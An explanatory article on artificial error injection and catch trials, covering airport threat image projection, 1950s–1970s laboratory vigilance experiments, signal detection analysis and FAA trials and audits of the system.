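# Artificial error injection and catch trials to sustain operator vigilance

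## Why fake targets are put into live work

Artificial error injection is the practice of placing fake targets, fake failures or known mistakes in the live work of people who watch for rare events. Employers do it partly to keep those people alert and partly to find out how much they catch. The best-known version runs at airport checkpoints, where software merges a stored image of a gun, for example, into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. If the security officer, usually called a screener, sees the gun and presses a button, a message appears saying that it was fake. Without that message, the security team would treat the gun as real. If the screener misses the fake gun, the conveyor belt stops and the screener gets a message to search the bag.

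Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described this procedure when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was beginning to install the software, called threat image projection (TIP), at large airports. FAA officials hoped that fictional threats scattered through a shift would make screeners more diligent, and they wanted a record of each screener's responses. *Threat Image Projection*, a public statement by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), whose officers later staffed US checkpoints, gives the same two reasons. It says that the fake threats keep officers "focused and attentive" and that the results allow the agency to evaluate individuals.

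An injected event is any fake target, fake failure or known error deliberately placed in live work. Names vary by field. In laboratory studies of monitoring, an artificial signal is a fake signal added to the few real ones. A catch trial is an item with a known right answer, mixed in with ordinary items to check whether the person is attending. A planted error, sometimes called a canary, is a known mistake in a document, a program or the output of an AI system that a person must check. In threat image projection (TIP), a fictional threat item (FTI) is a stored X-ray image of a threat that the software merges into the image of a real bag. A combined threat image (CTI) shows a whole bag with the threat already in it and appears between the images of real bags. The European Union's aviation security rules (2023) provide for both, and forbid any hint to the screener that a projection is coming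 or has happened until the system displays its message about it.

### Keeping people alert and measuring them

Injecting fake targets sustains detection if people catch more real events because the fakes are there. It measures detection if the share of fakes people catch is a good estimate of the share of real events they catch. Injection can do one without the other, though the two are easy to confuse because the same software is meant to do both.

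Fake targets can be used to measure how well operators detect real ones or to keep operators attentive, and a design that serves one purpose may not serve the other. An employer that plants a few very realistic fakes each month and never shares the results may learn something about the workforce without changing how anyone works. It would not learn much about any one person, because a score of 16 fakes caught out of 20, or 80%, has a 95% margin of error of roughly 18 points either way. Frequent fakes with artefacts (visible flaws that give them away) might keep a bored screener looking at the screen, but the score would mostly reflect skill at spotting the flaws. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) identifies a separate danger for each purpose: screeners who look for artefacts could miss real threats,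 and a score earned by spotting artefacts would be invalid as a record of detection.

Regulators and airports use TIP to measure screeners' performance. The European Union requires TIP systems to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries mandate TIP and that airports also use it to identify officers who detect too few threats. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Becker and colleagues describe training and monitoring as the main uses of TIP so far, and a direct gain in the detection of rare targets as only a possibility. TIP can therefore be widely used to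 measure screeners without much proof that it helps them detect rare targets.

Scoring individuals makes sense only if people differ in a stable way. Early laboratory work gave some evidence that they do. The U.S. Army's *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961), a plan for experiments relevant to soldiers' monitoring jobs, cited a study that tested the same people twice over four weeks. Their two sets of scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.91 on visual tasks and 0.36 to 0.91 on listening tasks. The Army also cited evidence from small samples that people who do well on one monitoring task need not do well on another. A record of fake guns caught may therefore be a poor guide to how the same person would do at a different kind of search.

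### The decline over a watch

Fake targets are added in the hope of sustaining detection, which tends to worsen the longer people monitor. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers patrolling the Bay of Biscay missed more U-boats the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He built a simulated radar display, the Clock Test, on which a pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally took a double step. According to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, his subjects' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later studies found that the decline ended after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

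Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It is an average effect, and in one study that the U.S. Army cited, 20 to 50% of the group did not show it.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or abolish the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. Feedback means telling observers whether their responses were right; older papers call it knowledge of results. By 1961 the U.S. Army listed as general principles that observers detect a larger share of signals when signals are more frequent and when they get feedback immediately, though it warned that the rule about frequency was probably too simple.

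Ordinary monitoring work provides few targets and little feedback. Real bombs almost never come through a checkpoint, and a screener who misses one gets no alert. An injected event adds a target, and the software can score the response immediately because the correct answer is already known. This is the basic argument for injection, but it doesn't establish what exactly improves when detection improves.

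### Seeing less, or saying yes less often

Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a target. The hit rate is the share of targets the observer reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of target-free items the observer wrongly reports. Together, the two rates make it possible to separate an observer's sensitivity from their criterion.

Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity from their criterion. In this theory, each X-ray image gives the screener some amount of evidence for a threat. Bags with bombs give more evidence on average than harmless bags, but the two ranges overlap because a tangle of cables can look alarming and a bomb can lie at an awkward angle. No cut-off therefore sorts every bag correctly. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It measures how well the observer can tell targets from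 non-targets, regardless of how readily they say yes. The criterion is the cut-off the observer uses, meaning the amount of evidence they require before reporting a target.

A hit rate alone cannot distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers both. A screener who catches 90% of the injected fakes may see well or may be flagging many harmless bags too, and the false alarm rate is needed to tell which.

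Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes over a watch, and Klein and Feltmate's review shows that the question is still unsettled. In the 1970s the psychologist John Swets found that the criterion grew stricter in study after study, while sensitivity usually held up. A pooled analysis by See and colleagues in 1995 then found falling sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions. Critics replied that many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms. A rate near zero has no room to fall, so a stricter criterion shows up in the calculations as lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but think it unwarranted to reject the loss of sensitivity altogether. The shift to a stricter criterion is better established than the loss of sensitivity.

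One explanation for why observers become stricter over time is that they start out expecting more targets than there are. As they learn the true rate, they report targets less often, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of targets. If this is right, injecting fake targets could counter the change by making targets more frequent. A 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun, which Klein and Feltmate describe, fits this explanation. Observers looked at rows of six disks and reported any row in which one disk was slightly larger than the others. As the share of such rows rose from 2% to 36% across conditions, hits and false alarms both rose, as they do when people demand less evidence.

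### How an ideal observer responds to rare targets

A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Take an observer who knows the prevalence p, uses the evidence perfectly and minds a miss exactly as much as a false alarm. This observer should report a target whenever a target is the more probable explanation of the evidence. By Bayes' rule, that is the case when the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if a target is there than if it is not) exceeds

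(1 − p)/p.

At a prevalence of one half the ratio has to exceed 1. At one in a thousand it has to exceed 999.

Suppose that evidence from target-free items follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and evidence from targets follows the same distribution shifted up by d′. The rule then puts the cut-off at d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′. With d′ = 2, the results are these:

| Prevalence | Likelihood ratio required | Cut-off | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
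|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.001 | 999 | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 0.03, after injection | about 32 | 2.74 | 23% | 0.3% |

The observer's sensitivity is the same in every row. When one item in a thousand is a target, the observer misses more than 99% of targets because almost anything suspicious is more likely to be harmless. Raising the prevalence to 3% with injected events makes the hit rate more than 30 times higher.

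In a million bags, 1,000 of which contain a real target, an observer without injection finds about 7 of the real targets and raises about 4 false alarms. If the software places fakes in another 29,000 bags, the observer finds about 230 of the real targets but also raises about 3,000 false alarms. That is roughly 13 extra false alarms for each extra real target found.

By the rule's own standard, injection makes things worse. Counting real targets only, the observer makes about 1,000 errors without it and nearly 3,800 with it. Injection is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than a false alarm. At an airport it plainly does, since a false alarm leads to a bag search and a missed bomb can destroy an aircraft. When the two errors differ in harm, the required likelihood ratio becomes (1 − p)/p multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. Raising the prevalence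 from 0.1% to 3% therefore moves the cut-off as far as persuading the observer that a miss is about 31 times as bad as a false alarm. A perfectly rational screener who already weighed the two errors correctly would need no fakes. The practical case for fakes is that human observers may not respond to consequences they have only heard about, and Mackworth's failure to improve performance by exhortation gives that some support.

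Real observers are also less extreme than the ideal one. They do not know the prevalence exactly, and they are slow to revise their expectations. In several experiments cited by National Academies Press, people who had trained with frequent signals continued to do better afterwards, whatever the new rate. Real observers also know that missing a bomb is worse than searching a bag unnecessarily. The 0.7% figure is therefore not a forecast for a checkpoint, but the tendency to miss targets as they become rare does carry over. Becker and colleagues describe it as real among trained radiologists and baggage screeners, and hard to reduce.

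The example also assumes that fakes look exactly like real targets. If the observer can tell them apart, the fakes no longer affect how the observer judges real targets. Items that look like real targets are still one in a thousand, so the ideal observer goes back to requiring a ratio of 999 for them, while easily catching every fake. The observer's score on fakes would be excellent, but it would not measure how many real targets are caught. Even with perfect fakes, the measured 23% applies only while the injection continues. Without it, the same observer would catch 0.7%, a rate that can't be measured with fakes because injecting them raises it.

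### Fake targets, fake failures and planted errors

The fake targets discussed so far appear in the material that a person inspects, such as a gun in a bag or a blip on a radar screen. These are fairly easy to undo. After the observer responds, a message explains that the target was fake, and the bag itself has not changed.

Faking a machine failure takes more care than inserting a fake target. Someone makes equipment that normally runs itself fail, or appear to fail, to see whether its supervisor notices and takes over. Because the supervisor's response acts on the real machine, a bad reaction to a fake fault can cause a real accident. A supervisor who has seen many fake faults may also hesitate over a real one. Besides expecting few failures, the supervisor may also have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the exercise is meant to counter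 both.

Planted errors can also go into work that a person is supposed to check, such as a wrong figure in a report, a bug in a program, or a false statement in a text written by an AI system. Automation bias is a concern here as well. If the checker misses a planted error, someone has to remove it, or the test will have damaged the product it was meant to protect. Mistakes also have no standard shape, unlike guns, so it is hard to know whether the planted ones resemble real ones. Prevalence may matter less, too. If the work already contains many mistakes, a few more will hardly change what the checker expects, although they can still be used to measure the checker's performance.

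Putting fake targets into live work differs from announced training. In a classroom or on a simulator, trainees know that every threat is an exercise, and they usually see far more threats than they would at work. TSA presents TIP as on-the-job training "in addition to the classroom training". On the job, a threat on the screen might be real, so the screener has to treat it as real.

Covert tests keep that uncertainty but use a real prohibited item, which a person tries to carry past the checkpoint unannounced. They test the whole process, from the X-ray image to the bag search and the handling of the passenger, whereas TIP tests only the screener's decision about an image. But each covert test needs a person, an object and a trip through the queue, so it would take a lot of effort to supply the steady stream of targets needed to change screeners' expectations.

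## Artificial signals in the laboratory, 1950s to 1970s

Extra targets are easy to add in a laboratory, and psychologists tested there whether they help operators stay vigilant. According to *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963), a final report to the US Air Force, investigators first checked the equipment when wartime radar operators missed targets. They found no fault in it and began to suspect the operators. In 1944 the psychologist Donald Lindsley and his associates reproduced the decline in detection on simulated radar screens.

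Frequent signals seemed to help observers. The number of real signals, such as enemy aircraft, can't be increased at will, but artificial blips are easy to add to a screen. W. D. Garvey, F. V. Taylor and E. P. Newlin tried this at the US Naval Research Laboratory, using artificial signals that observers could not tell from real ones. They reported in *The Use of "Artificial Signals" to Enhance Monitoring Performance* (1959) that the observers detected more of the real signals. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, a series of 14 experiments for the US Army, found this unsurprising because adding signals that look just like the real ones simply raises the signal rate, which sometimes helps by itself.

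That is hardly an objection for an employer, since the purpose of a fake is to raise the apparent signal rate. But it makes the result weak evidence about fakes that people can recognise. In 1961 Peter Colquhoun studied "unwanted signals", the harmless items that an observer must inspect and dismiss. His observers judged brightness for 40 minutes under three conditions: 72 signals among 72 harmless items, 12 among 12, and 12 among 132. Detection was best with 72 signals and worst with 132 harmless items. The two conditions with 12 signals differed only in the number of harmless items, so the extra items must account for the poorer detection. Fakes that people recognise may have the same effect, because observers must inspect and dismiss them too.

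In Colquhoun's experiment, detection fell during the 40-minute session in the two conditions where half the items were signals, but not where signals were scarce. More frequent signals can therefore help people catch more without stopping the decline over time. However, 40 minutes is short, and signals rarely make up half the items in a real watch.

### Expectancy, arousal and reward

Psychologists had three main ideas about why extra signals might help, and each implies something different about how to design them.

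James Deese proposed in 1955 that observers keep a rough average of the gaps between signals and use it to predict the next one. Their attention rises and falls with that prediction. C. H. Baker later used this expectancy theory to explain the decline in vigilance. An observer who misses a signal perceives a longer gap than there was, expects signals less often, attends less and misses more. An artificial signal would interrupt this cycle if the observer caught it and counted it as a signal. Observers who expect fewer signals should also adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one, as an ideal observer would.

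*Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973), a master's thesis at McMaster University, describes an experiment by McGrath and Harabedian. People watched for a brighter light or a louder tone, with gaps of 9 to 300 seconds between signals. When short and long gaps were equally common, people became more likely to catch a signal the longer they had waited for it, but when nearly half the gaps were under a minute, they became less likely to. Both patterns are what one would expect if people had learned the timing of the signals.

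People also seem to respond more to how often signals come than to the consequences of their answers. In 1971 Williges told observers both the probability of a signal and the payoffs for right and wrong answers. Their criterion for reporting a signal changed with the probability but not significantly with the payoffs. An earlier experiment by Levine did find an effect of payoffs, but its participants did not know the probability and had little other information to guide them. This gives some support to injecting artificial signals over telling people about the consequences of a miss.

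Expectancy theory, however, does not easily explain why a short rest restores performance, since resting teaches the observer nothing about how often signals come. Arousal theory explains this more easily. It holds that a stimulus both carries information to the brain and helps keep the brain alert, and that a monotonous display gradually loses its alerting effect. Any variety should then help, even if it has nothing to do with the task. McGrath found, for example, that people watching a display did better with varied background sounds than with constant noise. If arousal theory is right, an artificial signal does not need to resemble a real one to help.

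Arousal theory is weak because it can accommodate almost any result. When Bakan and Manley found that people did a listening task better blindfolded, they suggested that ordinary sights made people too aroused. Bodily measures such as heart rate and skin conductance might have settled how aroused people were, but they mostly failed to track performance.

The last explanation is that immediate feedback gives operators a small reward each time they detect an artificial signal. If this explains the benefit, artificial signals without feedback should have little or no effect.

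Adams tested the arousal account on a simulated air defence display. Six aircraft symbols moved slowly across a screen for three hours, and observers had to notice when the letter on one of them changed from G to F. Each change stayed visible for 20 seconds, so observers caught nearly all of them, and Adams measured how quickly they responded. All the observers worked at two signal rates, one change a minute and one every five minutes. Half only reported which aircraft had changed, while the other half also had to decide whether it was above or below the centre line and whether its number was odd or even.

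Responses slowed over the three hours. Making signals five times as frequent had no statistically significant effect on response time, which neither expectancy theory nor arousal theory easily explains. The slowing depended on the kind of response, and Adams concludes from this and later experiments that simple decisions helped prevent the decline, while the other sources of stimulation did not. This suggests that the response an artificial signal requires could matter more than how often such signals appear. But because hardly anyone missed a signal, the experiment cannot show whether decisions prevent misses.

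### Fakes that nobody could mistake for real signals

Bergum and Lehr tested the arousal idea with artificial signals that looked or sounded nothing like the real ones. They ran their experiments at Fort Bliss in 1961 and 1962 with about 600 National Guard trainees. Each sat in a soundproof booth facing a circle of 20 red lamps that lit one after another, so that a single light seemed to move round the circle 12 times a minute. Occasionally a lamp failed to light, and the trainee had to press a button.

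In the experiment on false signals, four groups of 20 watched for 135 minutes without a break, with 12 real signals an hour. The control group had only these signals. Two groups also had to respond to a separate light at the centre of the display, which came on 12 times an hour for one group and 6 times for the other. The fourth group had to press the button to turn off a loud tone that sounded 6 times an hour.

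The false signals did not help. All four groups caught fewer real signals over time, and the three groups with false signals tended to do slightly worse than the controls, though the difference was not statistically significant. Bergum and Lehr warn that monitoring scores vary so much from person to person that real effects are hard to establish, so an experiment with groups of this size might have missed a modest benefit. Other interventions in the same series produced large gains, so the trainees did have room to improve.

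Bergum and Lehr suspected that responding to the lights and tones had become a second task that competed with detecting the real signals. Responses to the false signals declined little, which they attributed to the signals' brightness and loudness. A supervisor who scored these trainees on false signals would have seen steady performance while their detection of real signals was falling.

Another of their experiments tested feedback on its own, without any added signals. For an hour, 20 trainees saw a green light after each correct response and a red one after each miss, 20 saw the lights for half the signals, and 20 got no feedback. The group with full feedback did best and the group with none did worst, but the differences were not statistically significant and did not carry over to a 90-minute session without feedback. Adams, by contrast, reports that training with feedback after each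 response produced a lasting improvement on the air defence display. Both results can be right, because Adams measured speed on a display where people missed almost nothing, while the Army measured misses.

Trainees who gained 20 cents for each signal they caught and lost 20 cents for each one they missed did better than the controls only in the first 20 minutes. In a later session without payment, they started level with the controls and then fell below them. A programme that relies on reward may therefore leave people performing worse when it ends. None of the 1960s experiments discussed here checked whether the same happens when artificial signals stop.

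Simpler measures worked best in the Army series. Ten-minute breaks between half-hour watches kept detection high whether real signals came 24 times an hour or only 6. Two people who watched together and could talk about the signals detected more of them than one person alone. Visits from a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant also helped a great deal, whichever of the two came. The visitor entered the booth about four times in 135 minutes, stayed until at least one signal had occurred, and pointed out any miss. These visits combined supervision with feedback on real signals, so it is unclear which of them improved detection.

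### Wilkinson's forty tones

The strongest result in favour of artificial signals comes from Robert Wilkinson's 1964 experiment, which varied both the feedback and how closely the artificial signals resembled real ones. Listeners had to distinguish 0.5-second tones from 0.37-second tones against white noise. Each hour-long session contained eight real signals. People attended one session a day for five days, three without artificial signals and two in one of four other conditions.

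Each of those four conditions added 40 artificial signals. In three of them, the artificial signals were identical to the real ones, and listeners got full, partial or no feedback, depending on the condition. In the fourth, the artificial signals were 0.66-second tones, longer than either of the ordinary tones, and listeners got full feedback.

With 40 artificial signals and feedback, detection of the real signals rose from 40% to 90%, or from about three of the eight to about seven. Artificial signals without the reward of feedback were ineffective. Signals identical to the real ones worked best. (Reece's review reverses that last ranking and has the longer tones ahead, but Wilkinson's own abstract puts the identical signals first.)

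The result without feedback is difficult to explain with the simplest form of expectancy theory. The forty extra signals made the total six times as large, so even a listener who caught only 40% of the signals would have heard about 19 in the hour instead of about 3. A listener who kept a running average of the gaps between signals should have noticed the change. Arousal theory doesn't explain the result either, since the extra tones added the same variety with or without feedback.

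Reward is the obvious explanation, but listeners also learn from feedback that they missed a signal and get some idea of how faint a difference to listen for. Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, found that when the defect rate changed between sessions, people adjusted their criterion if they got feedback. When the rate changed during a session, they adjusted if someone had warned them beforehand. Wilkinson's feedback may therefore have worked partly by showing listeners how common signals had become. If so, an employer could get some of the effect just by telling people the rate.

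Listeners also made more false alarms when artificial signals were present. Reece reports the conclusion that their criterion had become less strict. Therefore, some of the jump from 40% to 90% came from a greater readiness to say yes.

If a lower criterion alone explained the jump from 40% to 90%, the criterion would have to fall by about 1.5 standard deviations, under signal detection theory's usual assumption of two normal distributions with equal spread. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would then rise to about 6%, and one of 1% to about 21%. A smaller increase would mean that sensitivity had also improved. In a task with hundreds of harmless items an hour, a 6% rate would produce dozens of false alarms an hour.

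### Sensitivity or criterion

To tell the two apart, researchers in the 1970s returned to artificial signals and applied the measures of signal detection theory. Murrell published a reappraisal using these measures in 1975. In 1973, Reece had tried to hold the criterion steady by making signals more frequent as the session went on.

Reece tried this first with real signals, in a 90-minute listening task with four people per group. Groups that received more signals as the session went on had a steadier hit rate than groups with a constant number, and their criterion rose less.

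The second experiment tested whether artificial signals could do the same. Thirty students, ten in each condition, spent an hour looking into a viewing mask at nearly 1,300 white lines that appeared one at a time. Most were 3 cm long. A real signal was 1 mm longer, or 2 mm for the few students who could not see the smaller difference. An artificial signal was 2 mm longer than a real one, and students were supposed to notice it but not press the button. The table gives the number of signals in each quarter-hour and the sensitivity in the first and last quarter-hours.

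| Condition | Real signals | Artificial signals | d′, first quarter | d′, last quarter | Fall in hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 4, 4, 4, 4 | none | 2.07 | 1.90 | significant |
| More real signals | 4, 4, 7, 10 | none | 2.21 | 2.24 | not significant |
| Artificial signals added | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 3, 5 | 2.40 | 2.12 | not significant |

The hit rate fell clearly in the constant-rate condition but not significantly in the other two. The criterion grew stricter throughout in the constant-rate condition, while in the others it rose a little at first and then stayed level. Reece treats sensitivity as unchanged in all three because each value of d′ has a standard error of about 0.2 (slightly less in one case). On this reading, eight artificial signals in the last half-hour kept people from growing stricter but did not improve how well they could see the difference.

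The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The ten students each had four real signals per quarter-hour, or 40 in total, so one more or one fewer detection changes the hit rate by 2.5 percentage points. Reece tested the fall within each condition but not whether the falls differed between conditions. d′ fell by 0.28 with artificial signals and by 0.17 without them, a difference well within the error that gives little indication that artificial signals helped maintain sensitivity.

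Reece's procedure included no feedback, so the result also conflicts with Wilkinson's. However, Wilkinson's gain with feedback was 50 percentage points, while Reece found at most that a moderate decline disappeared. Even without feedback, artificial signals may keep the criterion from drifting, but they may need feedback to produce a large gain.

A longer and larger experiment bears on the same disagreement. Eighty-two university students monitored for two hours. Real signals made up 2% of items, and artificial signals, when used, made up 8%. Some artificial signals were identical to the real ones and others looked clearly different, and some were followed by immediate feedback from a machine. The identical signals significantly affected hits for real signals, while the significant effect of feedback was on false alarms. The decline over time depended on a combination of conditions. The experimenter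 concluded that feedback and closely matching signals can both improve detection. More hits without a matching change in false alarms would suggest better sensitivity, but the evidence for this is only tentative because the analysis treated hits and false alarms separately and did not calculate d′.

Work on real signals offers another hint. Loeb and Binford (1968), whose experiments Reece reviews, raised the share of signals from 1 in 24 to 1 in 12 and 1 in 6, and found that hits and d′ increased for both lights and sounds. In 1969, Stroh varied the share over a much wider range and found no significant effect. Reece concluded that signal probability matters in some tasks but not others, for reasons nobody had identified.

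Budin found in 1965 that a few dummy signals, which observers were not supposed to report, helped keep performance stable, while a large number made its decline worse. In a 90-minute experiment by Baker and O'Hanlon, a second display appeared beside the main one and in some groups showed two signals. Observers were then more likely to catch the next real signal, but their average performance over the whole session did not differ significantly from that of people who never saw the display. Reece suspected that the display's appearance had simply warned observers that signals were near. The benefit of an artificial signal may be largest just after it and fade before a rare real event arrives.

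Artificial signals that resemble real ones can raise detection in the laboratory, though feedback seems to account for much of the largest gain. A looser response criterion is better documented than any improvement in sensitivity.

### Students, short sessions and simple displays

Most of these experiments lasted between 40 minutes and three hours and used people who had never done the task before, but the decline may fade with experience. In Reece's listening experiment, the performance of the groups with a constant signal rate declined clearly on the first three days but more or less levelled off on the fourth and fifth. This is weak evidence, because each group had only four people, but artificial signals may have no decline to prevent after a few days of practice. Adams, however, tested people on nine consecutive days and again a week later, and found that a small decline within each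 session persisted without growing.

The practice sessions may have helped to create the decline. Before the main session, Reece gave people ten minutes of practice with signals in about 9% of items, then cut the share to 1.3%. In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley had trained people with signals in either 18% or 2% of items and tested them at either rate. The decline was greatest when the training and testing rates differed. A student fresh from such practice still has to learn how rare signals are, while a customs officer with ten years at the same X-ray machine already knows. The officer's problem may instead be a stable but very strict criterion, which few of these experiments studied.

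The decline also depended on how hard the signal was to see. In the third experiment, Reece adjusted the lines to each student's eyesight. Students who could pick the longer line 90% of the time showed no significant decline over an hour, those at 75% declined steeply, and those at 60% declined less steeply. These experiments mostly used one kind of signal at one level of difficulty, whereas real targets vary from obvious to nearly invisible within the same shift.

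Displays were also simple: a lamp, a tone or a line, with one thing to look for. Adams doubted that findings from such tasks would apply to the more complex systems then coming into use, where signals stay on the screen until someone deals with them. The decline in performance was small or absent on his own displays, and he thought it mattered little in practice for most systems. Embrey complained in 1976 that specialised laboratory work gave industry little it could use, and he studied people who inspected photographic film and pictures of nuclear particle tracks. An inspector searching a crowded photograph can fail to look in the right place. This rarely happens when a single line appears at the centre of a viewing mask.

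A false alarm in these experiments usually meant only an unnecessary button press, whereas outside the laboratory it could mean opening a suitcase, stopping a production line or scrambling an aircraft. This difference matters because much of the best-documented benefit came from observers becoming more willing to report a signal, which also leads to more false alarms.

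## Threat image projection enters airports, 1990s to 2000s

The idea of moving artificial signals from the laboratory into real work predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 described something similar as a frequent suggestion for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

The FAA took up the idea after years of poor test results. Its inspectors hid test objects in carry-on bags or on their bodies. Screeners missed 13% of these objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987, according to a government report that Flight Safety Foundation (2001) reprinted. In 1990, two years after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103, Congress directed the FAA to improve the human side of airport security.

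The FAA responded with the Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS). One part was computer-based training away from the checkpoint. The other, TIP, would test and train screeners while they worked. When Flight International reported on the programme, the FAA was extending the training part from 19 airports to another 60 and was still developing TIP. The FAA promised that TIP would simulate thousands of threats and scale each one to fit the bag.

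### The trial on the CTX 5000

Fobes and McAnulty (1995) planned a first trial of TIP in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*. A second plan followed nine months later for the CTX 5000, InVision's checked-baggage scanner. It uses computed tomography (CT), which combines X-rays from many angles into images of slices through the bag. The scanner's software examines every bag first. If it finds a possible explosive, it raises an alarm and shows the operator the images, an outline of the suspicious region, and details such as the region's density and mass. The operator then clears the bag or declares it suspect.

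Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, expected operators to get worse at detecting bombs for two reasons. Without real bombs to look at, they would forget how to work through a complicated image. They would also grow reluctant to declare a bag suspect, since nearly every suspect bag would prove harmless and false alarms have unpleasant consequences. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity would fall and their criterion would become stricter. Cormier and Fobes argued that fake bombs would counter both problems by showing operators what bombs look like and by sometimes making it correct to declare a bag suspect.

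They planned a pilot with four working operators in San Francisco, then a main trial with 10 to 15 newly trained operators there, in Atlanta and in Manila. In the main trial, each operator would work for at least eight hours without fakes and then take a test on the scanner while no baggage was coming through. The test had 15 alarms from bombs and 15 false alarms. Operators would then get five fakes a day for about two weeks and take a second test with new images. After that, they would get two fakes a day for two months.

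The plan included checks on the method itself. Some of the inserted images showed harmless bags that had set off the scanner. If operators declared these suspect more often than passengers' bags that had also set it off, something in the images was probably revealing that they were inserted. The trial needed only about 200 stored images, so Cormier and Fobes also wanted to know how soon they could reuse one. In the fourth week of TIP, the pilot operators would look at eight images from the first week and eight new ones and say which they remembered.

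The main trial, however, was a weak test of whether TIP works. To meet its minimum standard for success, operators' second score only had to roughly equal their first, and no comparison group worked without fakes. New operators would probably improve over two weeks anyway, so an unchanged score could mean that the fakes had no effect or even did some harm. The test also had a far higher share of bombs than live work. An operator who knows that half the alarms are bombs needs little evidence to declare a bag suspect, so the test would hardly detect the growing reluctance that TIP was supposed to cure. Cormier and Fobes acknowledged that the high share of bombs could affect operators' criteria, and that they might be unable to separate learning from motivation.

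Their document is a plan and contains no findings. They scheduled the final report for May 1997. A separate FAA project tested the same scanner at the same three airports, and the National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection* reviewed the results. At San Francisco, the scanner's software detected explosives about as well as it had in the laboratory, but operators' decisions measurably lowered the overall detection rate.

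That is less damning than it sounds. An operator who reviews only alarms can never find a bomb that the software has missed, so the detection rate of the whole system is

software's hit rate × operator's hit rate on alarms.

If the software catches 90% of bombs and the operator confirms 80% of those, the system catches 72%. Any operator who sometimes dismisses a real bomb lowers the detection rate, but operators are needed to dismiss false alarms, and San Francisco had many more of those than the certification standard allowed. TIP could in principle measure how many real bombs operators wrongly dismiss. The National Academies panel visited three sites and found nobody measuring how well the equipment performed in use.

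### TIP in the field

By 1999 TIP was running on the next model, the CTX 5500, at airports across the United States. Airlines were responsible for screening and hired contractors to do it. According to the US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999), the FAA had told the airlines to "turn TIP on" and given them almost no other instructions. Some contractors managed the software as they saw fit, and others ignored it. The FAA described a typical rate as one fake per 100 bags, give or take 25. The auditors found a busy machine showing one fake every eight bags, give or take two.

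At two airports, operators had learned passwords intended for supervisors. At one of them, operators had sometimes switched TIP off, and on another occasion they changed the rate from one fake in 50 bags, with a random variation of up to 100 bags, to one in exactly three, so they could get a perfect score by counting bags. The auditors reported the problem, and the FAA was supposed to have the password changed, but the old password still worked on a later visit. On 14 September 1999 the FAA assured the auditors that airline and contractor staff had no access to these settings. Two days later the auditors returned to one of the airports and met an airline employee who had already changed the rate.

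A 1996 law required the FAA to certify screening companies, and the FAA planned to judge them by their TIP results. The auditors advised the FAA not to rely on any of the data until proper controls had been working for long enough, and the FAA agreed.

Early versions also had more basic faults. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2002) lists fake threats that appeared at fixed intervals, when there was no bag in the machine, or at a size larger than the bag around them. It considered these problems largely solved by 2002, but still wanted more difficult images, such as threats partly hidden by clutter.

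The FAA also tested whether TIP scores reflected screeners' ability to detect real objects. In November 1998 and January 1999, it ran covert tests at Reno, the site of TIP's first field deployment, on the five screeners with the best TIP scores and the five with the worst. A member of the FAA's covert testing unit later alleged that a manager had told him to leave out a screener who did badly on TIP but exceptionally well with real weapons. The manager denied it, and the investigators found no evidence that he had excluded anyone. They faulted the study for using TIP scores that the screening company had collected well before the covert tests. The study also included only ten people, all from the extremes, so it could not have shown much about ordinary screeners.

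A laboratory study followed in 2000. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed to compare screeners' hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections on real threats, on FTIs (threats merged into real bags) and on CTIs (whole stored bags). The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the 2000 evaluation had shown TIP to be a useful additional measure of screeners' ability. Neither study addressed the first question in the 1996 plan, whether fakes help screeners catch more real bombs.

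### One fake gun, from library to log

At a cabin-baggage checkpoint today, the screener logs in with a personal ID so that the software can record each screener's performance separately. The software inserts a fake threat after a random number of bags, which varies around a set average, so that the screener can't predict the next one. Each time, it picks an FTI at random from its library and places it at a random position in the bag. The library holds each threat from several angles, so the random pick also determines whether a gun appears side-on or end-on.

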